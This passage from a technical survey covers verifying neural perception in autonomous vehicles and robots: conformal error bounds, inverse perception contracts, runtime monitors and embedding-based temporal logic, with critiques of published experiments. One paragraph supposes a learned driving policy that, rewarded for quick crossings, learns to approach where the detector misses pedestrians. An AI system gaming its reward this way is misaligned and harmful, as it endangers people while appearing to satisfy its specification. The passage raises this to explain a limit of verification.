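For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new data and ask how plausible it is that the error rates there lie within the old ranges. They use Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about a rate as a probability distribution. For each cell:

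1. Start with a distribution that treats all combinations of estimate probabilities as equally likely.
2. Update it with the counts from the new environment.
3. Draw many combinations from the updated distribution, and calculate the share that lies entirely within the old ranges.

This share is the confidence that the cell still fits. If the whole model fits with confidence 1 − γ, then, with the same confidence, the system meets the requirement in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

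α does not appear in this second guarantee. The new data test the ranges directly, so it no longer matters how likely the ranges were to be right in the old environment. α still determines their width, however. A smaller α gives wider ranges, which a new environment is more likely to fit, but which also lower the guaranteed probability of safety.

Suppose the model guarantees success in 58 percent of runs and the new environment fits it with a confidence of 78 percent. Multiplying the two gives an overall success rate of at least 45 percent. The calculation has to count the other 22 percent as failures because the model doesn't cover them.

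#### How well the test works

In the first experiment, a simulated agent must reach a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. In four data sets from the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the model's fitted confidence was between 65 and 78 percent. Peper and colleagues then added a constant error to the position estimates in ten other environments. The success rate dropped to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent, and the confidence was zero in all ten.

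These were easy cases, because even the smallest error tested halved the success rate. Peper and colleagues left out smaller errors because they were not certain whether environments with those errors belonged inside or outside the model. An engineer would most need the test for these environments.

The reported confidence is also the median over all cells, whereas the theorem requires every cell to fit. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But even if the 576 cells were independent and each fitted with 99 percent confidence, the confidence that all of them fit would be only 0.3 percent. The median distinguishes familiar environments from very different ones, but it isn't the 1 − γ of the theorem. Similarly, the published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a cell but not among the cells, so it does not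 by itself establish confidence 1 − α in the whole model.

The guaranteed probability depends heavily on the grid. When Peper and colleagues reduced the side of each cell from 1.0 to 0.5 units, the probability rose from 3.6 to 99.98 percent for the same system and requirement. In the second experiment, a car has to climb a hill using position estimates from noisy images. The guaranteed probability of success was 99.91 percent, but this was for starting points where the car was already near the top and moving at or close to full speed.

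### What the ranges cover

The four approaches give up different assumptions:

| Approach | The result covers | No longer assumes | Still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing study, with FACT | error rates compatible with the samples | exact error rates | one fixed mix of conditions, one rate per cell |
| Conservative perception models | compatible rates, and all states inside a cell | exact rates, one rate per cell | a fixed mix of conditions, a good enough logistic curve |
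| Scenario-based verification | sequences of listed conditions, many starting distributions | one fixed mix of conditions | exact rates, one rate per cell and condition |
| Unified verification and validation | compatible rates in the old environment, plausible rates in the new one | exact rates, an unchanged environment | one rate per cell, representative new data |

In all four rows, the probability of an error is assumed to depend on the current state, and in one case the lighting, but not on errors in earlier frames. For example, if each new image fails the aircraft's runtime check with a probability of 17.9 percent, independently of earlier images, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But a shadow that caused the first failure may well cause the next nine, and the pilot would then have to take over much more often than the model predicts.

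The bounds from an interval MDP hold even if frames aren't independent, as long as the probability of a miss, given everything that has happened so far in the run, stays within the assumed range. If a detector keeps missing the same dark coat, the probability of a miss may be 2 percent before the first miss and 90 percent after it. A range of 1 to 3 percent then no longer applies, even if it is correct for the average frame.

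An interval MDP could use the extra bit that Motro and Ghosh add to each object's state to have one range for the probability that a gap in detection starts and another for the probability that it ends. Estimating these two ranges can take far more video than estimating one average miss rate. Suppose 1,000 consecutive frames contain 20 misses in three gaps. The estimate of how often gaps start is then based on only three events, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.9 percent per frame. The probability that a gap ends at the next frame could be from 3 to 38 percent. At 3 percent, three quarters of gaps would last ten frames or more.

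## Conformal error bounds on detectors and state estimators

A network that estimates a distance almost always makes some error, and a controller with a safety margin needs a bound on that error. The robust barrier filters described earlier, for example, take their error bound ε as given. Conformal prediction computes such a bound from past errors and guarantees that the next error will stay within it with a known probability. This gives a uniform perception contract that the network meets with that probability.

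### Split conformal prediction

The usual version, split conformal prediction, uses cases that played no part in training the network:

1. Choose a score that measures how wrong a percept is, such as the absolute error of an estimated distance.
2. Run the finished network on n held-out cases and compute their scores.
3. Sort the scores and let C be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
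4. For a new image, report the estimate plus or minus C.

With 199 cases and α = 0.05, k is 190. If the 190th smallest error is 1.4 m and the network estimates that a pedestrian is 12 m away, the interval runs from 10.6 to 13.4 m. The car in the crosswalk example must react to a pedestrian closer than 11 m, so it would have to brake.

The engineer can choose the score. If only overestimates are dangerous, the score can be the estimate minus the true distance. C then limits the error in that direction only and is usually smaller. For a detected box, the score can be the farthest any side must move outwards for the box to contain the true one. If C is 12 pixels, the system moves every side out by 12 pixels.

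The guarantee is that the new score is at most C with probability at least 1 − α. It assumes that the n old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The proof is short (ignoring ties, which do no harm):

1. Rank all n + 1 scores together. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks.
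2. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k.
3. The new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 exactly when fewer than k old scores lie below it, which means that it is at most C.

The proof requires no assumptions about the network, but a poor network will have a large C. If k is greater than n, there is no k-th score and C is infinite, so a finite C requires at least (1−α)/α cases, which is 19 for 95 percent coverage and 99 for 99 percent.

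### Objects without a box

If a detector misses a pedestrian entirely, there is no box to enlarge. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), conformal methods for detectors can cover such objects in only two ways. One is to calibrate the confidence threshold above which the detector reports an object. A technique called conformal risk control lowers this threshold until the share of missed objects in the calibration images, after a small correction, is at most a limit α. The expected share in a new image is then also at most α.

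Other methods keep the threshold fixed and enlarge the existing boxes until they cover the missed objects too. This fails on images with no boxes to enlarge. In a study of railway signals, this failure prevented two of three detectors from meeting the budget.

*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) ranks a detector's candidate boxes by confidence and uses calibration to decide how many of the top boxes to keep. Its experiment leaves out objects that fill less than a thousandth of the image. In an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, this excludes a person 35 pixels tall and 17 wide, so the guarantee does not cover many distant pedestrians.

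### What the coverage averages over

Lindemann and colleagues point out in their survey that conformal coverage is marginal, meaning it is an average over both the calibration data and the new case.

An engineer usually calibrates once and keeps the bound, and an unlucky set of calibration cases can make C too small. With 99 cases and a target of 95 percent, the true coverage falls below about 91 percent in one calibration out of twenty. The engineer can reduce this risk by setting C to a higher-ranked score. With n cases, raising the quantile level by √(ln(1/β)/2n), the term from Hoeffding's inequality, gives confidence 1 − β that the bound meets its target coverage. For 2,000 cases and 99 percent confidence, the level rises from 95 to 98.4 percent.

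Averaging over new cases is more dangerous, and more data doesn't reduce the danger. As with a conformance rate, all the failures can come from one situation, such as people in dark clothes at night. At 95 percent coverage, C doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how large the largest 5 percent of the calibration errors are.

Lindemann and colleagues note that no method can guarantee 95 percent coverage for every possible image without further assumptions. A method can guarantee it for each of a few conditions, such as day and night, if each condition has its own calibration set. Some methods also widen the interval for images that look difficult, which makes the intervals more useful, but the guarantee still holds only on average. The detection studies reviewed in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* split their data by object class or not at all.

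### One score per frame or one per run

A safety proof needs the error bound to hold in every frame of a run. To guarantee this with 99 percent probability over 600 frames using the union bound, the engineer must keep each frame's failure probability to at most 0.01/600, and calibrating at that level takes at least 59,999 frames. Alternatively, the engineer can score each run by its largest error in any frame. The 99 percent level then applies to whole runs, and 99 calibration runs are enough.

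| | One score per frame | One score per run |
|---|---|---|
| Score | error in the frame | largest error in the run |
| Level | 99.9983% | 99% |
| Minimum data | 59,999 frames | 99 runs |
| Must be exchangeable | the calibration frames and a frame of the new run | the calibration runs and the new run |

The frame method needs 59,999 frames, and the run method needs almost as many, since its 99 runs contain 59,400. But each frame in the frame method must come from a separate drive. Frames from one drive resemble each other more than they resemble a frame from a new drive, so they are not exchangeable with it. The run method uses one score per run, and errors within a run can depend on each other in any way because the proof relies only on comparisons between whole runs.

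At these minimum sizes, C is the largest error in the calibration data, so a single outlier frame can determine it. With 999 runs, C is the 990th smallest score, and the sizes of the nine largest scores do not affect it. An engineer who wants 95 percent confidence that one particular bound covers 99 percent of runs needs 299 calibration runs.

Scoring whole runs has two drawbacks. One constant C has to cover the worst moment of the run, even if the network is accurate the rest of the time. The bound also holds only for runs of the calibrated length, so a bound from 20-second runs doesn't directly apply to a two-minute drive.

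### Bounds that vary with the state

A network's errors often depend on the system's state. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the states into M regions and bound the error separately in each, instead of using a single worst-case constant. A run's score for a region is its largest error there. They calibrate each region's bound at level 1 − α/M, so the failure probabilities add up to at most α, and every error in the run stays within the bound for its region with probability at least 1 − α.

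Verisig, a reachability tool, then computes all the states the system could reach with errors within these bounds. The true trajectory stays in this set with probability at least 1 − α, so if the whole set is safe, the trajectory is safe with at least that probability.

More regions give tighter local bounds, but each region must meet a stricter confidence level. With seven regions and α = 0.05, each needs at least 139 runs. Waite and colleagues place the boundaries with a genetic algorithm, aiming to keep the bounds small in states the system visits often and early in a run, because the effects of early errors grow as the analysis proceeds.

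They tested the method on mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from an image, while the controller received the true velocity. They recorded 4,000 runs of up to 90 steps, used 500 to place the regions and 1,500 to calibrate them, and kept 2,000 for testing. The table gives the widest reachable set on a track 1.8 units long, at 95 percent confidence. The time-based method in the last row lets the bound vary with the time step instead of the state.

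| Bounds | Widest reachable set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| one constant | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |
| time-based | 0.225 | 1,044 s |

With a constant bound, the car could be almost anywhere on half the track. State-dependent bounds take more computing time because a reachable set that straddles two regions splits into branches, and Verisig must analyze each one.

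In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) gave the time-based method more tuning runs, which reduced its widest set from 0.225 to 0.177. The state-dependent set was still smaller, but verifying the full range of starting positions took 256 hours instead of 48. The bounds from seven regions held in 95.2 percent of 2,000 test runs.

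Geng and colleagues also verified a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. The perception errors were concentrated near the corner. With nine regions, they proved that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls, compared with 19.99 cm for the time-based method. They merged similar branches to keep the number manageable. Limiting each step to 25 branches reduced the computing time from 212 to 49 hours but reduced the proven distance to 9 cm.

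Both papers use images with a kind of blur that was absent from the network's training data, to show that the method copes with a change in conditions. But the calibration runs were blurred too. The experiments show that calibration can make up for a badly matched network, but they don't test what happens if conditions change after calibration.

A small bound in a region does not always mean that the network is accurate there. If no calibration run enters some part of the state space, Geng and colleagues merge that part with a neighbouring region. The guarantee still holds, because new runs of the same controller will rarely go there either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests writing such bounds into the specification of the interface between perception and the rest of the software. That specification would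 also have to name the controller used for calibration.

### When the controller acts on the bound

Waite and colleagues verify a fixed controller that never uses the bounds. Many engineers want a bound precisely so that the controller can act on it, and this leads to an objection:

1. Engineers record calibration runs with one controller and compute C from them.
2. The coverage proof requires a new run to be exchangeable with these runs.
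3. The engineers build C into the controller, which now brakes earlier or keeps a larger distance.
4. The changed controller takes the system to different states, so the camera delivers different images.
5. The new runs are not exchangeable with the old ones, and the proof no longer applies.

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calls this closed-loop distribution shift. Step 5 follows only if the *errors* are distributed differently. If the network is as accurate at 15 m as at 10 m, the old bound can still hold for a car that keeps a larger distance. But if the old controller never drove at 15 m, the calibration runs cannot show whether the network is as accurate there.

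The problem is worse when software uses the network's output to search for the best action. Suppose all 100 candidate routes through a room are blocked, and the network has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting each one as clear. A planner that takes any route reported as clear will find one 63 percent of the time, and that route will always be blocked, even though the network is right about 99 percent of routes on average.

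A policy that learns by trial and error can make the same kind of selection over thousands of runs. If it earns a reward for crossing quickly while the perceived trace contains no *ped*, it may learn to approach at an angle from which the detector misses people. Its perceived trace would satisfy the specification, and bounds calibrated on an earlier policy would be weak evidence about its errors.

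The simplest fix is to recalibrate with the changed controller. Suppose a car has to stay 10 m behind another, and the error bound is always 5 percent of the gap. Calibration at 10 m gives a bound of 0.5 m, so the car moves back to 10.5 m. The bound is 0.525 m there, so the car moves back to 10.525 m, and after a few rounds it settles at about 10.53 m. If the bound grew by more than a metre for every extra metre of gap, the car would never settle. Dean, Matni and colleagues require S·Φ < 1 for the same reason.

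Exchangeability holds again once the controller's margin is at least as large as the bound calibrated from runs that used that margin. Every change to the controller requires a new set of runs, and each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

### Calibrating at every state

A bound that holds separately in each state still holds when the controller visits different ones. Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, place a grid over the states and take many noisy sensor readings at each grid point, for instance from a simulator. Conformal prediction gives a bound C_j at each point j. If every state is within distance r of a grid point, then at any state, with probability at least 1 − α,

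error ≤ max C_j + (L_p·L_q + 1)·r

Here L_p limits how fast the sensor reading changes with the state, and L_q limits how fast the estimate changes with the reading. A robust barrier filter uses the bound and updates its action before the car can move far enough to use up the remaining margin.

The simulation used a one-tenth-scale car with 64 lidar rays in a hallway 1.5 m wide. With α = 0.25, the error bound was 0.34 and the filter used a margin of 0.35. In 100 runs of 30 seconds, the car stayed safe in 93 percent, compared with 16 percent with an ordinary barrier filter.

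The theorem guarantees much less than 93 percent. It gives a probability of 0.75 for one interval between updates and 0.75ᵐ for m intervals, which is under 6 percent for ten. Because the error bound takes up almost the whole margin, the car has to update within about a hundredth of a second, so a 30-second run takes thousands of intervals. A guarantee of 95 percent over 4,000 intervals would require about 78,000 readings at every grid point. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the noise is independent from one update to the next, so the formula doesn't cover a reflection that persists across updates.

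Yang and colleagues estimated L_p and L_q from samples, so the bound between grid points isn't fully proven either. Lidar is a difficult case for this assumption because when a ray moves past the edge of a wall, its reading jumps from the wall to whatever lies behind it, and no finite L_p bounds that jump. Geng and colleagues observe that small movements of their racing car can change the lidar scan dramatically.

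### Calibrating on whole rooms

Dixit and colleagues treat each room as a single calibration case. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, has to cross an 8 m by 8 m room without hitting chairs. A pre-trained network called 3DETR draws boxes around the chairs it detects. A room's score is the smallest distance that every side of every box must move outwards for the boxes to contain all chairs visible from any of 2,000 sampled positions. The resulting bound doesn't depend on the robot's path, as long as the robot looks from those positions.

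The calibration used 400 simulated rooms. With 99 percent confidence over the random draw of calibration data, the enlarged boxes are correct from all sampled positions in at least 85 percent of new rooms. A planner that stays within the space known to be free then avoids collisions in at least that share of rooms.

The boxes had to grow by about 0.75 m on each side. That would block most paths, but the robot can combine its views. If the boxes from every position contain the chairs, then so does the overlap of all the boxes seen so far, and the overlap shrinks quickly as the robot moves. This requires every view to be right, because a single wrong one can permanently mark part of a chair as free space.

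For comparison, Dixit and colleagues calibrated a second bound on the average over both rooms and positions, which enlarged the boxes by only 0.05 m. They tested both bounds in 100 new rooms, then repeated the test with a planner that weighted the remaining distance to the goal ten times as heavily. A misdetection here means that the robot's map showed part of a chair as free space at some point.

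| Calibration | Planner | Rooms with a misdetection | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| average over positions | original | 54% | 14% |
| average over positions | changed | 64% | 2% |
| worst position | original | 0% | 0% |
| worst position | changed | 2% | 0% |

Both bounds had a target misdetection rate of 15 percent. The averaged bound missed this target by a wide margin, but feedback may not be the main reason. Even on a fixed path, a bound that is right for 85 percent of views will usually fail somewhere along the path. The effect of changing the planner is better evidence of closed-loop distribution shift, but with 100 rooms per setting, a difference between 54 and 64 percent could be due to chance. The experiment clearly shows that average coverage can hide failures.

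In 30 real rooms, the robot was safe in 90 percent of trials with the worst-position bound. With the averaged bound, it made a misdetection in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The worst-position bound still left the robot about 0.4 m of free space in a passage 1.8 m wide.

Retraining the network on similar rooms reduces the enlargement of the boxes but leaves fewer rooms for calibration. When Dixit and colleagues used 200 rooms for retraining and 200 for calibration, the boxes grew by 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94 percent of the test rooms. With 300 for retraining and 100 for calibration, the boxes grew by 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76 percent.

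This kind of calibration takes 800,000 views, 2,000 of each of 400 rooms, which is practical only in simulation. The guarantee also requires new rooms to come from the same distribution as the simulated ones and the chairs to stay still. On a road, the sampled positions would also have to include those of every other vehicle and pedestrian. Other work considers moving surroundings, including *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (2026), which covers moving obstacles, and *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026).

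### Allowing for a limited shift

Robust conformal methods keep the old calibration data and assume that the distribution of scores changes only by a limited amount. One measure of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, the probability that the score is at most C falls by at most ε, so coverage is still at least 1 − α − ε. To restore coverage of at least 1 − α, the engineer calibrates at the stricter level 1 − α + ε.

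Guaranteeing 95 percent coverage under a shift of ε = 0.04 requires calibrating at 99 percent, which takes at least 99 runs instead of the 19 needed without a shift. If ε is 0.05 or more, no finite bound is possible. For 99 percent coverage, ε must be below 0.01.

The shift has to be measured in scores rather than states. If the old controller always followed at 10 to 11 m and the new one follows at 12 to 13 m, the two state distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1 even if the network's errors are identical.

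It is hard to know ε for a new controller because engineers cannot measure how much the controller changes the errors without running it. Once they have enough runs to measure the change, they can calibrate on those runs directly. A robust bound makes more sense for a change that has little to do with the controller, such as the gap between simulation and reality, which Lindemann and colleagues name as a common reason for the shift. Engineers can then estimate ε from a modest number of real drives, though the estimate also needs a confidence interval.

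### Adjusting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the bound while the system runs, raising it after each miss (a step where the error exceeds the bound) and lowering it slightly otherwise. This works without exchangeability, even if the controller keeps changing, but it guarantees only the long-run share of misses. For a target of 1 percent and a typical step size of 0.01, the standard theorem allows the share over 600 frames to exceed the target by up to 17 percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't limit when misses occur, so they could all fall in the second before a collision.

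*Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines this technique with barrier functions for robots whose movements are subject to unknown noise. A robot that can measure its position can compute each prediction error a moment later, once it knows how far it moved. The conformal STL monitors of Lindemann, Qin and colleagues treat the state up to the present as known and bound the error in a forecast of the rest of the run. This error can also be measured a few seconds later, by comparing the forecast with what happened.

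A perception error concerns the present state, and the system rarely learns the true value. A car that estimated a pedestrian's distance at 40 m can check the estimate once it is close enough to measure the distance accurately. If the detector never reports the pedestrian, there is no estimate to check, so the adaptive method counts no miss.

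## Monitoring and correcting perception while the system runs

A tester who knows the true state x can check a percept against the contract M(x), but x isn't available to a car on the road. Suppose the car is 9 m from a crosswalk, travelling at 10 m/s, and the network outputs "none". This percept violates the pedestrian contract if somebody is at the crosswalk and satisfies it otherwise, and the car can't determine which is the case.

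The true state is available in a simulator. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta use it in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* to monitor contracts for a driving system in CARLA. One of their contracts allows errors of up to 2 m in the estimated positions of other cars. After a crash, the violated contract shows whether perception or control failed. The monitor also finds component failures that could have caused a crash but did not.

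Engineers don't have access to the true state while the system runs. They can invert the perception contract to get the set of states that could have produced a percept. They can also work out in advance which sequences of percepts are safe whatever the true states are, or evaluate the temporal formula directly on features that a network extracts from the image.

### From a percept back to the possible states

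The inverse contract collects all states in which the contract allows a given percept z:

M⁻¹(z) = { x : z ∈ M(x) }

If the network conforms to M, the true state is always in this set. At 10 m/s, the pedestrian contract allows "none" only if there is no pedestrian or the pedestrian is at least 11 m away, so a car that receives "none" from a conforming network can rule out a pedestrian closer than 11 m. The car can't rule out any state when it receives "pedestrian", because the contract allows that percept in every state.

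Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned an inverse contract for a quadcopter that lands on a pad. The quadcopter uses conventional vision software, not a neural network, to find a printed marker similar to a QR code and calculate the pad's position. Most of the error in this estimate comes from a time lag between the camera and the motion-capture system that measures the quadcopter's position.

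The inverse contract itself is a small neural network. It takes the drone's state and the estimated pad position, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. Sun and colleagues trained it on 5,000 measurements, with one penalty for ellipsoids that miss the pad and another for large ellipsoids. The drone may turn off its motors only inside a box above the pad, 10 cm long, 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. It proceeds as follows:

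1. Measure the pad's position and compute the ellipsoid.
2. If the ellipsoid is too large to fit in the box, fly towards its centre as far as its surface, and measure again.
3. If it fits, fly to the height of its top, directly above its centre, and turn off the motors.

If the final ellipsoid contains the pad, the drone turns off its motors inside the box. It landed safely in all ten test runs. A version that used the raw estimate failed in nine of ten.

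In a separate test, the ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19 percent of measurements. Sun and colleagues took about 300 measurements, and one miss in 300 is 0.33 percent, so this figure is based on about one miss. When they increased the camera lag, the miss rate rose to as much as 11.05 percent. The average rate can also understate the risk, because the drone lands only when the ellipsoid is small. If one ellipsoid in ten is small enough, the miss rate among those could be ten times the average. There is also no guarantee that a second measurement will be more accurate than the first, so the drone might never land.

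### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Miao and colleagues use an inverse contract to correct the percept before it reaches the controller. They posted their paper in September 2026, but a version was in circulation by 2024. At each step, the correction works like this:

1. Compute the set M⁻¹(z) of states that could have produced the percept z.
2. Among those that lie in the invariant R, pick the state with the highest risk J.
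3. Work out what a perfect observer would report in that state, and give this to the controller.

For a single distance, the car assumes the shortest possible value. If the pedestrian could be anywhere from 10.6 to 13.4 m away, the car behaves as if the distance were 10.6 m.

The risk function J must rank states so that any action that keeps a state inside R also keeps every less risky state inside R. Safety then follows. If the network conforms, the true state is in the set, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The controller is safe with perfect perception, so its action would keep the chosen state inside R. By the condition on J, the same action keeps the true state inside R.

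The proof assumes only that the network conforms to the contract. If the contract were also correct for the original controller, the system would be safe without any correction. The method is useful when the network's errors are too large for the original controller but someone has measured their size.

The condition on J suits braking better than steering. A car near the left edge of its lane must steer right, and one near the right edge must steer left. Any risk function ranks one of these states at least as high as the other, and the steering that keeps the car in its lane from the higher-ranked state can push it out from the other. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if both states are possible. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk function by trial and error to meet the condition.

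The method was tested on cruise control in the CARLA simulator, where a car follows another vehicle and keeps its lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them when its controller used the true state. When YOLOv8 and LaneNet estimated the state, the car was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather, and it hit the other vehicle or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios (73 percent) safe.

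The correction's success depended heavily on the controller. Each of the three controllers had 15 unsafe scenarios, and the correction recovered all 15 for one, 12 for another and 6 for the third, although the roads, weather and networks were the same.

Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to non-conformance, meaning that at some point the true state lay outside the computed set. They learned the inverse contract from 5,000 examples with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated queries give a spread of possible states. On new data, the set contained the true state in only 91.2 percent of cases. At that rate, the true state probably also fell outside the set at some point in many of the 33 recovered drives, so non-conformance alone does not explain which drives failed.

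In the recovered scenarios, the corrected car took on average 2.8 percent longer to finish than a car with perfect perception. Its time could not be compared with the uncorrected car's because that car had not finished safely. In clear weather, where no correction was needed, the corrected car still took 1.0 to 4.6 percent longer than with perfect perception.

### Sequences of estimates that are safe in every case

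*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* returns to the aircraft that follows a taxiway with TaxiNet. Its method models only the controller and the aircraft's movement, and lets the network's estimates take any value. It then derives the weakest assumption on the estimates, one that keeps the aircraft safe and forbids nothing unnecessarily:

1. Add an error state that the model enters when the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35° away from the centreline.
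2. Work backwards from the error state, and mark every situation in which no later estimate can prevent the error.
3. For each sequence of estimates, collect all situations the system could be in. If any of them is marked, the sequence is unsafe.
4. Remove the unsafe sequences. The monitor accepts the rest, and aborts when the next estimate would make the sequence unsafe.

An assumption's alphabet is the set of events it can mention. An alphabet with both true positions and estimates allows the most permissive assumption, because the same wrong estimate may be harmless in one position and dangerous in another. But a monitor with this alphabet would need the true position at every step, and the aircraft uses a camera because it lacks that information. The monitor's alphabet must therefore contain only estimates. This generally makes the assumption stricter, and for some systems the assumption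 then permits no sequence of estimates.

Estimates alone can be enough, even though any of them may be wrong, because the model has a known starting position and no randomness. The estimates determine the controller's commands, and the commands determine where the aircraft goes. The monitor is in effect doing dead reckoning, working out the aircraft's position from its starting point and every turn since.

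The monitor's size fits this explanation, since it has one state for each combination of distance and heading ranges that the aircraft can safely reach. With three ranges for distance from the centreline and three for heading, it has seven states. With 101 distance ranges, it has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. If the network estimates that the aircraft is to the left and heading right, the controller steers straight, as it would with the correct estimate, and the monitor accepts the estimate. If an estimate makes the aircraft turn right, then in the model the aircraft moves to the right-hand third of the taxiway, heading right. The monitor then accepts only estimates that make the aircraft turn left.

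The larger alphabet is still useful before deployment. It yields rules such as "if the aircraft is on the right and heading right, the estimate must be one of these three". These rules form a perception contract derived without any images. The project's industrial partner uses them to help set requirements for the network.

The monitor's guarantee holds for any network in any lighting, so it requires no data about the camera. But it depends entirely on the model of the aircraft's movement, which is coarse. In this model, an aircraft heading 10° to the left counts as heading straight, so it can hold that course forever without leaving the centreline. A real aircraft would drift 8 m sideways after travelling about 46 m.

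The monitor also aborts often. The probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The error rates listed for one network imply about a 49 percent chance of an abort within ten control steps. In the model, every abort prevents a violation. But the model is coarse, and a single turn moves the aircraft sideways by a third of the taxiway. In the finer model from the earlier probabilistic analysis, the unmonitored aircraft failed in fewer than a fifth of ten-step runs, so many of the aborts would probably be needless on a real taxiway.

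### Temporal formulas over image features

Both approaches need a percept with a defined meaning, such as a distance or a label. Two papers from May 2026 instead evaluate temporal formulas on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called an encoder, computes from an image. Images of similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings.

Kapoor and colleagues call their language Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL). An engineer defines a proposition p with one or more reference images, such as images of an empty gripper. The proposition is true if the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference is at most a threshold ε. Its robustness value is ε minus that distance. In one of the paper's examples, ε is 0.409 and the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The formula "always p" has robustness 0.409 − 0.427, or about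 −0.02, and the monitor raises an alarm in the fourth frame, when the gripper grasps the object.

The threshold determines which errors the monitor makes, and Kapoor and colleagues propose two ways to set it from labelled runs:

- The F1-optimal threshold gives the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a single number.
- The conformal threshold uses one score per calibration run, the largest distance in any frame where the proposition really holds. With probability at least 1 − α, the monitor then detects the proposition in every frame of a new run where it holds.

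The conformal guarantee limits only false negatives, so even an infinite threshold, which would make the proposition count as true in every frame, would satisfy it. Whether the conformal threshold is the safer option, as Kapoor and colleagues present it, depends on the formula. The guarantee helps with "never enter zone C", because failing to detect C hides a violation. In "eventually reach A", a false report of A hides the violation, and a looser threshold makes such reports more likely.

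The first test of ETL used 100 recorded drives of a simulated car. For reaching a goal, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For entering a danger zone, where recall matters more, it lowered recall from 0.94 to 0.92. The monitor correctly identified the order of two goals in every test drive.

The next test used simulated robot arms. The two baselines also work on embeddings, but they learn what successful runs look like and flag anything unusual. The table gives F1 scores.

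| Task | ETL, F1-optimal threshold | ETL, conformal threshold | PCA-kmeans | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.585 | 0.534 |
| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.815 | 0.992 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.751 | 0.790 |

On five tasks from DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, ETL had an average F1 score of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024. ETL identified the order of the phases correctly in four of the five tasks, while Qwen did so in two.

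A further DROID test shows that a proposition can have perfect recall and still be useless. In 15 recordings, a robot grasped an object and later released it. The proposition "released" had a recall of 1.000 but a precision of only 0.162, because an open gripper looks much the same before the grasp as after the release. The monitor's output for this proposition was correct in only 16.3 percent of frames. Together, these figures imply that the monitor reported "released" in almost every frame.

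Even so, Kapoor and colleagues report that the monitor correctly identified "hold, then release" in all 15 recordings. But every recording contained that sequence, so a monitor that always output yes would have scored just as well. The monitor they tested would almost certainly report the task as complete even if a robot grasped an object and never let go.

### One monitor for many rules

ETL needs a calibrated threshold for each proposition, and it gives no guarantee for a whole formula. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that engineers can train once and then use for many STL formulas about the recent past, such as "the front clearance has been sufficient for the last 16 steps". The monitor estimates a formula's robustness from images and subtracts an error bound. If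 the result is above zero, the monitor certifies the current step as safe. Otherwise, it reports "uncertain".

They compare two designs:

- The rolling monitor estimates seven current quantities, such as clearances, at every step and stores them. It subtracts the error bound from each stored value, then evaluates the formula.
- The semantic monitor directly estimates 70 building blocks, such as the smallest front clearance over the last 16 steps. It combines them with "and" and "or", then subtracts the error bound.

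Hoxha and colleagues prove that no representation with less information than these building blocks can support every combination of them if the robustness must be computed by functions, such as minimum and maximum, that never decrease when an input increases and never enlarge an error. With such functions, one calibration can cover all combinations, because if no building block is overestimated by more than its bound, no combination is either. For their main results, however, they recalculated a tighter bound for each formula from stored errors, and such a bound covers only that formula.

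The error bound comes from conformal prediction at a 90 percent level, calibrated in two ways. The first uses the error at a single random time in each run, and its guarantee holds at a random time in a new run. The second uses the largest error in each run, and its guarantee holds at every step of a new run.

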